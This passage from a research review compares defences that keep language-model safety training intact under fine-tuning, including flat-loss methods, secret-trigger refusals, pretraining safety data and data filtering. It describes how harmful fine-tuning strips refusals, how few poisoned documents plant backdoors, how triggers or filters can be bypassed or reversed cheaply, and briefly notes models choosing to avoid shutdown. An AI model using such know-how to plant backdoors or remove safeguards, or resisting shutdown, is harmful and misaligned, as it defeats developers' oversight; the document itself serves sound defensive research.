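| 20 examples, one pass | 43% | 35% | 30% |
| 20 examples, three passes | 63% | 58% | 41% |
| 40 examples, one pass | 61% | 50% | 50% |
| 60 examples, one pass | 63% | 59% | 55% |

SAM gave clear protection against 20 examples, but much less against 60. An attacker who has 20 suitable examples can probably find 60, so this protection is easy to overcome. SAM reduced general ability only slightly, with an MMLU score of 42% compared with 44% for NPO alone. It also helped when the group fine-tuned on unrelated news articles, mathematics problems or film reviews, which is closer to accidental erosion.

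SAM helped little with a radius ρ of 0.001 and interfered with the unlearning at 0.1. The group used 0.01. At least with this method, then, a developer can't keep increasing the radius to protect against larger attacks.

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, tried to reach a flat region without any further training. Their method, low-rank extrapolation, starts from the weights before and after safety training. For each weight matrix, it calculates the change ΔW that safety training made, keeps only the few directions that account for most of this change, and moves the model further along them:

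W_LoX = W_before + ΔW + α Proj_k(ΔW)

Proj_k keeps the top k directions, and α sets how far the model moves. The group chose the smallest k that reproduced the original safety almost completely. For a Llama-2-7B model they had trained on 65,600 safety examples, k was six directions per matrix, and they set α to 1.25.

They compared LoX with mixing a few safety examples into the fine-tuning data. The table gives the share of harmful requests that led to harmful responses after fine-tuning. Dolly, like Alpaca, is a collection of everyday instructions. The ten disguised examples are the ones Qi and colleagues wrote without harmful content.

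| Fine-tuning data | No defence | LoX | Safety examples mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Dolly | 52% | 7% | 0% |
| Alpaca | 32% | 9% | 4% |
| Ten disguised examples | 84.3% | 42.3% | 14% |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% | 57% |

Mixing worked at least as well as LoX in every row except the last. However, mixing requires control over the fine-tuning, whereas LoX changes only the released weights, so it could protect an open-weight model.

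LoX was less reliable elsewhere. When the Llama model had learned from only 22,500 safety examples, LoX reduced harmful responses after fine-tuning on Alpaca from 69% to 56%, but raised them after fine-tuning on the ten disguised examples from 69.3% to 81.3%. In two versions of Mistral, it lowered the rate after Alpaca by only three percentage points. Moving too far along the safety directions made models produce nonsense, and the group had to reduce α to 0.5 for one of the Mistral models.

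A higher learning rate also weakened LoX's protection. When fine-tuned on mathematics data at a learning rate of 0.0001, the model with LoX was no safer than the one without it after one or six passes through the data, and was less safe after two.

Perin and colleagues attribute the benefit to flatness. They mapped the rate of harmful responses across a plane through the weights and found that the original model sat in a narrow safe region, while LoX had moved it to a broad one. The map shows a rate rather than a loss, and this rate can stay at zero while the probability of refusing falls, as long as refusing remains the most likely response. The map would look much the same if LoX had simply moved the model further from the boundary of the safe region without lowering the curvature of the refusal loss. Either effect would be useful to a developer, but the result is weak evidence for flatness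 in particular.

LoX also requires the weights from before safety training. If the developer has published those too, as some do, an attacker can start from them and has no safeguard to remove.

### A plateau for harmful answers

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, flatten a different loss. Their harmful loss is −log p for compliant answers to harmful requests, so it is high as long as the model refuses. Fine-tuning on harmful examples lowers this loss by following its slope. If the safe model sits on a high plateau, where the slope is close to zero, the same examples should change it less. The group defines sharpness as

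L_sharp(θ) = L_harm(θ) − min_{‖φ − θ‖ ≤ ρ} L_harm(φ)

which is the most that an attacker could lower the harmful loss without moving the weights further than ρ. Safety training minimizes this quantity together with the usual loss on refusals. SAM, by comparison, would look for a low, flat valley of the refusal loss.

Antibody is a defence for hosted fine-tuning and has two further parts. During the customer's training, it gives each example a score,

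r = log [p(the example's answer) / p(a standard refusal)]

and weights the examples in each batch in proportion to exp(r/τ), where τ is a setting that controls how strongly the scores count. If τ is 1, an example whose score is 3 lower than another's gets about 5% of its weight. A model that still refuses gives harmful answers low scores, so it learns little from them. The remaining part belongs to safety training. It moves the weights one step towards compliance and trains the model to refuse from there, a brief rehearsal of an attack.

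Nguyen and colleagues added the parts one at a time. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, 80% of them school mathematics problems and 20% harmful.

| Defence | Harmful responses | Accuracy in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| Flat harmful loss | 13.0% | 16.0% |
| Flat harmful loss and weighting | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| All three parts | 1.2% | 15.1% |

Flatness alone roughly halved the rate of harmful responses, and the method's other parts accounted for the rest of the reduction. The complete method was less effective when the customer's task was general instructions. There, 24.2% of responses were harmful, compared with 11.4% for Lisa, an earlier defence that alternates between the customer's data and safety examples.

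The weighting acts only during fine-tuning, so someone who downloads the model can leave it out, but the plateau comes with the model. How well the plateau protects the behaviour probably depends on the mixture of fine-tuning data. A harmful example with a small gradient has little influence on the step when most of the batch is harmless, but if every example is harmful, no larger gradient competes with it. Adam's rescaling would also turn small gradients into steps of ordinary size. The tests that varied the share of harmful data went no higher than 25%, so they don't show whether the protection survives fine-tuning on only harmful data. In the same tests, harmful responses stayed rare at lower learning rates but began to rise markedly at 0.0001, ten times the group's standard setting.

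### Random changes and worst-case changes

All these methods try to make a safeguard less sensitive to weight changes, but large models already tolerate most small ones. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) shifted the weights of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in random directions and tested their knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety. Scores barely changed up to a certain distance, then collapsed. For refusals in Qwen2.5-7B, the group concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions leave the score unchanged when the typical change per weight is 0.01.

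These basins were wider in larger models, while a model with 0.5 billion weights showed a gradual decline instead. The safety basin was as wide as the one for basic abilities in the Llama and Qwen models but much narrower in Mistral. The basins appear only in tests that mark each answer as right or wrong. When the group measured the probabilities of the answers, the loss changed smoothly. A developer who tracks only the refusal rate could therefore see no change until the model is close to the edge of the basin.

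The group then searched for the most damaging direction, and a short move along it destroyed every ability they tested in every model. Both results can hold because a random move, as in Springer and colleagues' calculation, has only a tiny component along the few steep directions. Karim and colleagues' backdoored classifier, for example, had about 11 million weights. Its steepest direction had a curvature of 574, but the curvatures of all its directions added up to only 6,626, an average of about 0.0006. By the second-order approximation, a short move along the steepest direction would raise the loss nearly a million times as much as a typical random move of the same length.

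Real fine-tuning falls between these extremes. Chen and colleagues compared three weight changes from fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, scaling each to the same length as the random ones. The change that produced Qwen's official long-context version resembled a random direction and preserved safety within the basin. The change from fine-tuning on Alpaca left a narrower basin. Safety collapsed quickly along the direction produced by ten training steps on harmful examples, but mathematics, programming and general knowledge remained intact.

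The group also proves a limit on how much damage any fine-tuning can do. Suppose random noise with a standard deviation of σ is added to every weight, and the noisy model has an average safety score of p, between 0 and 1. If fine-tuning then moves the weights by a total distance of D, the noisy model's average score is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This holds for any direction, even the worst. For Qwen2.5-7B, the group established a score of at least 0.9 with σ = 0.003. The formula then guarantees a score above 0.5 only while D is less than about 0.004. The noise itself moves a model with 7 billion weights by a distance of about 250, so the model tolerates random moves more than 60,000 times as long as those covered by the guarantee. One Adam step on all the weights, at a learning rate of 0.00001, covers a distance of roughly 0.8. In practice,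 the guarantee would expire before the first step was complete.

Chen and colleagues suggest widening the basins by adding random noise to the weights throughout pretraining. When they fine-tuned a 127-million-weight model trained this way on Alpaca, it lost less of its earlier ability than models trained with a standard optimizer or with SAM. The small model didn't refuse requests before fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show that noise protects safety training. They also reason that ordinary fine-tuning should do less harm than random noise, since it is meant to improve the model. But Qwen's safety declined sooner in the direction of Alpaca fine-tuning than in random directions, which doesn't quite fit that reasoning.

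In Fan and colleagues' experiments, the order was reversed. After three passes over 20 examples of the removed knowledge, SAM held accuracy to 41%, while random changes held it to 58%. The models and behaviours were too different for a strict comparison, but the pattern makes sense. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't particularly tend to move weights in the direction where the loss is steepest, although Springer and colleagues argue that a task gradient can turn towards it. Preparing for typical changes may therefore be enough to slow accidental erosion. A tamperer, however, trains directly on the behaviour that the safeguard blocks, and that gradient leads almost straight in the steepest direction.

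SAM trains the model against changes in that direction, but only up to the distance ρ, and a tamperer chooses how far to move the weights. Someone adapting a model to a harmless task has a reason to stop early, because large changes eventually damage the abilities they want to keep. A tamperer may be able to avoid that damage. In Chen and colleagues' test, ten steps broke the safeguard while the model's other scores stayed the same.

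## Can a secret trigger keep safety training in place?

A defender can also copy backdoors more closely by tying refusals to a trigger. *BackdoorAlign* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for hosted fine-tuning, under the name Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment. The provider chooses a secret prompt, trains the customer's model to refuse harmful requests when that prompt is present, and then adds the prompt to every conversation. As with an ownership watermark, only the model's owner knows the trigger.

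### How the method works

The provider first prepares a few safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals. It puts the secret prompt, a string of 150 random word fragments, in front of the system prompt in each of them, and leaves the customer's own examples unchanged. It then fine-tunes the model on both sets together, which adds a second sum to the usual fine-tuning loss:

Σⱼ −log p(aⱼ | z, sⱼ, uⱼ; θ)

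Here j runs over the safety examples, and z is the secret prompt. As before, s is a system prompt, u is a user's message, and a is the wanted answer. When the customer later uses the model, the provider puts z in front of the system prompt for every question, and the customer never sees z.

The secret prompt stops the provider's safety examples from contradicting the customer's harmful ones. Suppose a customer uploads 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, and the provider adds 11 ordinary refusals. The model then sees similar requests answered in opposite ways, and the harmful answers outnumber the refusals. If the provider adds the secret prompt to the refusal examples, the model can learn to refuse when the prompt is present and comply when it is absent. Triggers helped protect Zhan and colleagues' backdoors in much the same way. Wang and colleagues even expect the customer's harmful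 examples to strengthen the link between the prompt and refusal, because those examples show the model how to respond when the prompt is absent.

The method implants a new, conditional refusal during the same training run that damages the original refusals, rather than making the originals survive. It relies less on the persistence of backdoors than on how few examples it takes to implant one.

### Results with 11 safety examples

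Wang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 100 harmful examples as the attack. They used 11 safety examples, one for each category of prohibited use in Qi and colleagues' test set. They counted an attack as successful if the response contained no standard refusal phrase. GPT-4 also rated how harmful each response was, from 1 (harmless) to 5. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (2024), they tested on 275 requests and kept these separate from the ones available for safety examples.

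| Model | Fine-tuning data | Average harmfulness | Attack success | Accuracy on science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | None | 1.11 | 3% | 51% |
| Llama 2 | Harmful examples only | 4.68 | 95% | 51% |
| Llama 2 | With ordinary safety examples | 2.49 | 35% | 51% |
| Llama 2 | With secret-prompt safety examples | 1.22 | 4% | 52% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | None | 1.25 | 5% | 82% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Harmful examples only | 4.86 | 76% | 70% |
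| GPT-3.5 Turbo | With ordinary safety examples | 4.55 | 60% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | With secret-prompt safety examples | 1.73 | 15% | 69% |

Llama 2 became almost as safe as it had been before the attack. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved greatly but still failed to refuse harmful requests about three times as often as the original model did. The harmful examples had also lowered its science score, and the defence had no effect on that score.

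A real customer would usually want the model to learn a task as well, so the group fine-tuned Llama 2 on 1,000 examples of either dialogue summaries or database queries, mixed with the 100 harmful examples. The task score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the model's wording matches a reference answer.

| Task | Added to the task data | Attack success | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | Nothing | 7% | 0.48 |
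| Dialogue summaries | Harmful examples | 72% | 0.48 |
| Dialogue summaries | Harmful and ordinary safety examples | 23% | 0.47 |
| Dialogue summaries | Harmful and secret-prompt safety examples | 11% | 0.46 |
| Database queries | Nothing | 9% | 0.95 |
| Database queries | Harmful examples | 56% | 0.95 |
| Database queries | Harmful and ordinary safety examples | 15% | 0.92 |
| Database queries | Harmful and secret-prompt safety examples | 7% | 0.91 |

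The customer loses a little quality on the task, though not much more than with ordinary safety examples. When the customer's data contained nothing harmful, the group used 55 secret-prompt examples, and attack success fell below 1% on both tasks. They did not try 55 ordinary safety examples in this case, so it is unclear whether the secret prompt helped.

Seeing the secret prompt in every conversation does not make the model refuse everything. Wang and colleagues explain that the original model already refuses harmful requests, so a few examples are enough to tie that behavior to the prompt. Those examples are too few to teach it to refuse harmless requests, which it has never learned to do.

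### What the secret prompt adds

Two tests on Llama 2 show that the model learned to connect the prompt with refusing. Leaving the prompt out after training raised the attack success rate from 4% to 26%. Adding it to a model trained with ordinary safety examples made almost no difference (33% with the prompt, 35% without).

Random text worked slightly better as a trigger than meaningful text. Attack success was 4% with random text, 7% with a safety prompt written by GPT-4, and 8% with Llama 2's standard system prompt. The gap between 4% and 8% is only 11 of the 275 test requests. Wang and colleagues suggest that random text is easier to learn as a trigger because it stands out more. Longer random prompts also worked better, up to about 150 tokens.

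The choice of safety examples mattered more. Attack success was 8% with 11 requests drawn at random from the group's pool, but 21% with 11 requests written by a language model. The pool came from the same collection as the test requests, so the best result may depend partly on how closely the safety examples resembled the test. A provider might not be able to match its examples this closely, because it can't know which harmful requests its customers will make.

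The method also worked when fine-tuning used LoRA, with attack success of 3%, compared with 40% for ordinary safety examples. It also protected against an attack that contains no harmful content but trains the model to adopt a new, "absolutely obedient" identity. Attack success fell from 89% to below 1% in Llama 2, and from 49% to 5% in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The clearest benefit of a secret trigger is that the provider needs fewer safety examples. When Wang and colleagues used ordinary safety examples, attacks on Llama 2 succeeded 33% of the time with 100 examples, 10% with 200 and 5% with 300. However, 300 refusals are not hard to collect, and a provider that has them could get nearly the same protection without a secret. Using fewer examples would matter more if it kept the model from refusing harmless requests, a problem Ruellan and Benavides-Prado saw after replaying 500 safety examples. Wang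 and colleagues tested general ability, but not harmless requests that look dangerous.

### Tests by other groups

Other researchers have compared their own defences with this method, with much less consistent results. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, fine-tuned four models with LoRA on 1,000 examples, normally with 10% harmful data. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* used the same design and added two more combinations of model and task. It gave both kinds of safety training ten examples, so the comparison is fair in that respect. The table shows the share of unsafe responses to harmful requests.

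| Model | Customer's task | No defence | Ordinary safety examples | Secret-prompt method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Film reviews | 48.0% | 9.2% | 7.2% | Yang and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B | News topics | 17.6% | 16.8% | 16.4% | Yang and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B | School mathematics | 56.0% | 17.6% | 38.8% | Yang and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B | General instructions | 20.4% | 10.8% | 6.8% | Yang and colleagues |
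| Llama-3-8B | News topics | 73.6% | 18.8% | 30.8% | Yang and colleagues |
| Qwen-2-7B | News topics | 49.2% | 7.2% | 8.4% | Yang and colleagues |
| Gemma-2-9B | News topics | 32.0% | 7.6% | 7.2% | Yang and colleagues |
| Qwen-2-7B | School mathematics | 30.0% | 7.2% | 8.4% | *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* |
| Gemma-2-9B | School mathematics | 50.0% | 2.8% | 4.8% | *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* |

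The secret-prompt method helped in all nine rows, but it beat ordinary safety examples in only four, and its average was slightly worse (14% unsafe responses, compared with 11%). This conflicts with Wang and colleagues' main result, that a secret prompt makes a small number of safety examples far more effective.

The tests may not have been entirely fair to the method. Yang and colleagues do not say whether they added the secret prompt when they tested the models, and Wang and colleagues had found that leaving it out raised the attack success rate from 4% to 26%. Yang and colleagues also report that both kinds of safety examples work well only within a narrow range of learning rates. Both groups that ran the tests were proposing their own defences, so they had little reason to look for the settings that best suited this one.

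Some of the unfavourable results are still hard to dismiss. When Yang and colleagues took the harmful examples from a different collection, HarmBench, 5.2% of Llama 2's responses were unsafe with no defence, 14.0% with the secret-prompt method and 2.4% with ordinary safety examples. The method could also leave the customer with a less capable model. In *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, Qwen's accuracy in mathematics was 66.4% after plain fine-tuning, 63.0% with ordinary safety examples and 54.6% with the secret-prompt method.

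An earlier comparison, in *Safe LoRA* (2024), also gave mixed results. It reports that, with the method applied, attack success rates were 15% and 11% for two Llama models fine-tuned on dialogue summaries with harmful examples mixed in, close to Wang and colleagues' own result. But after fine-tuning on the harmless Alpaca data, the rate for Llama 2 was 83%. The average harmfulness score was only 2.56, so many of these responses were probably not fully harmful, but the defence had clearly not preserved the model's refusals.

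### Does the triggered behaviour survive later training?

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the provider implants the refusal while the customer's training is under way. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, instead implanted useful behaviours first and then trained the models further, which is a more direct test of persistence. They define a beneficial backdoor by a trigger T, an activation mechanism A that detects the trigger, and a utility function U that gives the wanted behaviour. For an input x, the model responds with

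U(x) if A(T, x) = 1, and f(x) otherwise

where f(x) is the original model's response. The same formula describes a harmful backdoor, so whether a backdoor is beneficial depends on the behaviour its owner chooses for U.

The group implanted four behaviours in four models of 7 to 13 billion weights: refusing harmful requests, answering in a set style, stating who configured the model, and giving medical answers only to authorized users. They trained each behaviour with LoRA on 200 ordinary examples and 200 that had the trigger, a short marker in the system prompt. The trigger activation rate, the share of test inputs on which the implanted behaviour appears, averaged 0.97 with the trigger and under 0.02 without it. With the trigger, the rate was 1.00 for refusals in all four models and lowest for medical access in Gemma, at 0.82.

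In the Llama-3.1 and Qwen models, 10 to 20 triggered examples were enough, and a trigger of a few word fragments worked about as well as a longer one. Wang and colleagues had needed a longer trigger, perhaps because it had to compete with 100 harmful examples in the same training run. The models mostly kept their general ability, although Qwen's accuracy on film reviews ranged from 72% to 86% depending on which behaviour the group had implanted.

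For refusals, a low activation rate without the trigger is a problem. In one of the group's examples, a user asks for an app that helps drivers evade speed cameras. The model refuses if the trigger is present and otherwise helps. A model that behaves this way on harmful requests in general will comply with them unless someone includes the trigger.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the models either on Dolly, the everyday instructions, or on programming data. The implanted behaviours often survived Dolly, which resembled the data used to implant them, but the programming data weakened some of them. In some models, refusals weakened more easily than the other behaviours. When a behaviour weakened, the trigger produced it less reliably, but it did not start to appear where it wasn't wanted. The group calls this tamper resistance, but neither dataset was meant to remove the behaviours, so the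 experiment tests whether fine-tuning weakens them by accident and gives little evidence about tampering.

Li and colleagues also found that the behaviours lasted best when later training left the system prompt, which contains the trigger, mostly alone, and weakened when the new data contained strong or competing system instructions. They therefore recommend the approach for services whose owner keeps the system prompt fixed or restricts changes to it. Safety training would be harder to preserve when a business trains a chatbot on its own detailed instructions, which is probably common.

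Triggers in the same model can also interfere with each other. When the group implanted all four behaviours in one model, they still worked in the Llama-3.1 and Qwen models, but medical access became much less reliable in Gemma. A provider that already uses triggers for other purposes would have to test them together with the refusal trigger.

### Who controls the prompt?

In hosted fine-tuning, the provider adds the secret prompt, so the customer can't leave it out, even after learning what it is.

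A leak before training would be more serious, because a customer who knew the secret prompt could include it in their own harmful examples, which would contradict the safety examples. Wang and colleagues chose random text partly because users might guess a meaningful prompt and do this, but they did not test what happens when the prompt is known. In that case, the method would probably work no better than ordinary safety examples, which left attack success at 35% in Llama 2 and 60% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. A provider could reduce this risk by generating a new prompt for every fine-tuning job and checking uploaded data for old ones. This would take little time, since the 11 safety examples added about two seconds to each pass through the data in Wang and colleagues' test on Llama 2.

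With an open-weight model, keeping the trigger secret hardly matters, because the user controls the prompt. Someone who wants harmful answers can run the model without the trigger. They can also fine-tune it without the developer's safety examples, so even the 26% that Wang and colleagues measured without the trigger is too optimistic here. An attacker who plants an ordinary backdoor doesn't have this problem, because they want the behaviour to appear and can supply the trigger.

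A developer could reverse the trigger's role, so that the model refuses by default and a secret trigger unlocks the restricted answers, as in Li and colleagues' medical-access task. Users could then no longer avoid the refusals by leaving out the trigger. But the model would again have to refuse on ordinary inputs, with no trigger to separate those refusals from the user's training data, so fine-tuning could erode them like any others.

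## Does teaching a behaviour earlier in training make it last?

Teaching a behaviour earlier may make it last longer, but nobody has yet separated the effect of teaching it early from the effect of using more data. Most of the safeguards described so far are added after a model has learned nearly everything it will know. A developer who trains a model from scratch can act sooner, by adding examples of safe behaviour to the early training data or by leaving dangerous material out. Leaving material out has so far held up better against tampering.

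### Pretraining and post-training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word fragment, or token, in text that comes mostly from the web. Many developers end pretraining with a stage called midtraining, which uses better text and longer documents. Post-training is all the fine-tuning that follows, including safety training.

Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models on 550 billion tokens before post-training and only about 4 billion during supervised fine-tuning. If a behaviour lasts longer when more data supports it, then behaviours learned in pretraining should outlast those added later. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites a theoretical argument for this by Ji and colleagues, based on data compression. They argue that fine-tuning weakens a behaviour more when it was learned from a smaller dataset,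 so a fine-tuned model tends to drift back towards what it learned in pretraining.

Teaching a behaviour early also gives later training more chances to overwrite it. The conjecture therefore holds only if early behaviours become embedded firmly enough to make up for the extra exposure. Adi and colleagues' early watermarks survived better than their later ones, which fits the conjecture, but the early ones also had a whole training run in which to take hold.

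### Backdoors planted during pretraining

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether behaviours implanted in pretraining survive post-training. They trained models of 0.6 to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens. To poison a model, they wrote 0.1% of its training text to implant one of four behaviours. The poisoned models then went through supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization for helpfulness and safety. They called a behaviour persistent if the poisoned models still differed measurably from unpoisoned ones.

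| Implanted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, in up to 100% of responses |
| Repeating the prompt, which may contain private information | Yes | Persisted, most clearly in larger models |
| Preferring a certain product or stating a certain falsehood | No | Persisted |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | Did not measurably persist |

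Gibberish persisted even when only 0.001% of the text was poisoned, or about a million tokens.

The behaviour that failed to persist was also the one that the safety training opposed most directly. In *Sleeper Agents*, by contrast, backdoors survived safety training. Zhang and colleagues found that the trigger still often made their models produce incoherent text, and they suggest that the models may not have been capable enough to learn the intended behaviour. The failure to persist is still a warning for defenders, because a tamperer who trains on harmful answers opposes refusals just as directly as safety training opposed this backdoor.

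The experiment can't show whether early teaching helped the other three behaviours persist, because the group did not also implant them in finished models for comparison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the timing in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, although their main result is about quantity. In models with 0.6 to 13 billion weights, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor that produced gibberish, but 100 were not. The number needed hardly depended on model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

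The group took copies of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, saved about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and near the end. They trained each copy on the same kind of poisoned text, which taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. All three copies learned the backdoor after about four batches of examples, so it was no easier to teach early in pretraining than late.

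Further pretraining on clean text weakened the backdoor only slowly. In the copy from near the end of pretraining, each tenfold increase in the number of clean steps lowered attack success by roughly the same amount. The rate of decline also depended on how the group had mixed poisoned and clean text, in ways they could not explain. Training that opposed the behaviour worked much faster, and 250 steps on German questions with English answers brought attack success close to zero.

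Souly and colleagues also varied the order of examples within fine-tuning. When the poisoned examples came first, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards removed the backdoor almost completely. When 100 or more poisoned examples came last, the backdoor worked very well. Twenty poisoned examples, however, could implant the backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end. They have no good explanation for this but suspect that the clean examples had made the backdoor harder to learn. If so, early training might sometimes protect a behaviour by making competing behaviours harder to learn later.

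### Safety examples in pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried teaching safe behaviour during pretraining, using models with 1.7 billion weights. They scored web text for harmfulness on a scale from 0 (safe) to 5. They rewrote moderately harmful text as educational material that explained the risks, and turned the most harmful text into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request and articles about why the behaviour is wrong. They also inserted a special tag throughout harmful passages so that the model would learn to recognize such content.

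All the models then had the same kind of post-training, including training to refuse, after which nearly all attacks on them failed. Differences between the models appeared once the group fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems.

| Pretraining data | Attack success after fine-tuning on mathematics |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safe and rewritten text | 33.6% |
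| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral education | 20.0% |
| Full method, with tags | 8.4% |

Training the model on only the safest text made it less robust than training it on all of the text. Maini and colleagues argue that a model trained without harmful content doesn't learn how to respond to it.

The 8.4% probably depends partly on the group's software, which checks several possible continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to lead to the harmfulness tag. Someone who runs an open-weight model with ordinary software wouldn't have this protection, so 20.0% is a better guide to what the training data alone can do.

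When the group introduced the tags only in post-training, attack success after fine-tuning on mathematics was about 30%, compared with about 8% when the tags were in the pretraining data. But pretraining also gave the model far more tagged text, so the lower attack success could be due to quantity rather than earlier timing.

Tice and colleagues found that much of the benefit doesn't require starting early. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights, with and without synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. Where included, these documents made up about 1% of the data. They then asked each model to choose between two actions in a range of scenarios, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. Before post-training, the model without the documents chose the misaligned action (the one its developers wouldn't want) 45% of the time, and the model with them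 did so 9% of the time. After the same post-training, and when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the models chose it 34% and 9% of the time, respectively.

However, most of the improvement remained when the group added the documents only during midtraining, the last 10% of training before post-training. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit without repeating all of pretraining.

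Another of their models was trained on documents about badly behaved AI systems. This raised its rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% at first, but after post-training the rate was lower than the ordinary model's, so teaching the tendency early did not make it last in this case. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing many examples of a bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct.

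These questions measure what a model says it would do, and the post-training was not meant to undo the earlier training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a harder test, in which models were trained further on educational texts about chemistry. All the models got worse on tests of the desired values, but those that had learned the values from the first token still did better than the others. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) declined with every method. Replay, in which safety examples made up 5% of the new training data, restored both the values and the resistance, and was needed even for models that had safety data from the start of pretraining.

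### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can try to prevent a model from learning dangerous knowledge instead of teaching it to withhold that knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for biology that could be relevant to weapons. They used harmless but related knowledge as a stand-in to study the method without handling the most dangerous information.

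Their filter first searched each pretraining document for technical terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 biology papers. About 92% of the documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. A small classifier, trained partly on documents labelled by experts, then screened the rest to determine which to remove. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The group also tried a stricter version that skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged by the word search.

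One study compared models with 6.9 billion weights trained on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering certain topics out of the data. On multiple-choice questions about the filtered topics, where guessing gives 25%, the unfiltered model scored about 44% and a filtered one about 34%. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. General knowledge hardly changed, with MMLU scores of 45.7% for the unfiltered model and 44.7% for the filtered one.

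The group then tried to teach the missing biology back by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Some runs updated all the weights and others used LoRA. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best post-training methods. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

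Filtering also withstood harmless fine-tuning. Training on general encyclopaedia text did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the missing topics. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activations when the model processes dangerous topics.

This protection lasts because the model never learned the knowledge, so an attacker has to supply it, and ten examples can't cover a field of biology. Refusal training and unlearning, by contrast, often leave the knowledge in the weights.

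O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so giving it a search tool could undo much of the protection. Circuit breaking made this harder, and combining it with filtering worked better than either defence alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant text in the prompt. The group also tried adding false biology to the training data, hoping that a misinformed model would be harder to correct than an ignorant one. This gave no clear benefit and sometimes improved the model's scores on the dangerous topics.

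Ten thousand steps is also less protection than it may seem. The group points out that someone who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the training data to be the larger obstacle, since the dataset and test questions they borrowed cost more than $200,000 to make.

### The cost of reversing a filter

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues at AISI, the University of Oxford and other institutions have since measured this cost in protein models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, 2026). Developers of such models already use filtering as a safeguard. ESM3-open and Evo 2, for example, were trained without data on many viruses. The team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights from scratch and, in the strictest version,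 removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from the data.

As intended, filtering made the models worse at predicting hidden parts of viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect grew with model size. From 8 million to 3 billion weights, filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

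The group then fine-tuned the models on the viral proteins they had left out, until each matched an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how much computing this took for the task of predicting hidden parts of proteins. One exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The costs assume the group's price of $4 an hour for an H100, a standard AI chip.

| Model size | Computing needed (exaFLOPs) | Approximate cost |
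|---|---|---|
| 8 or 35 million weights | Less than 0.04 | Less than $0.15 |
| 150 million weights | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million weights | 4.1–4.6 | $13–15 |
| 3 billion weights | 14–24 | $47–79 |

Even for the largest model, the fine-tuning used less than 0.5% as many tokens as pretraining. It also did little damage to the model's other abilities, so an attacker could use it without making the model much less useful.

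Larger models cost more to restore because filtering had put them further behind. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. But if the cost grew only in proportion to size, restoring a model with 300 billion weights would cost at most about $8,000, which many organisations could afford. The trend is uncertain because they trained only one model for each combination of size and filter.

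They also estimate that one fine-tuning run like those in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, and they say that recovering the lost performance takes roughly 10,000 steps. The run therefore seems to have come close to the limit of the defence.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Both found that filtering works but takes little compute to reverse. The main difference is how easily an attacker could get the training data. Most of the relevant protein sequences are public, but an attacker would have to find and prepare good text about dangerous biology. Neither study's tests included the work of collecting data, so we don't know how much protection this gives in practice.

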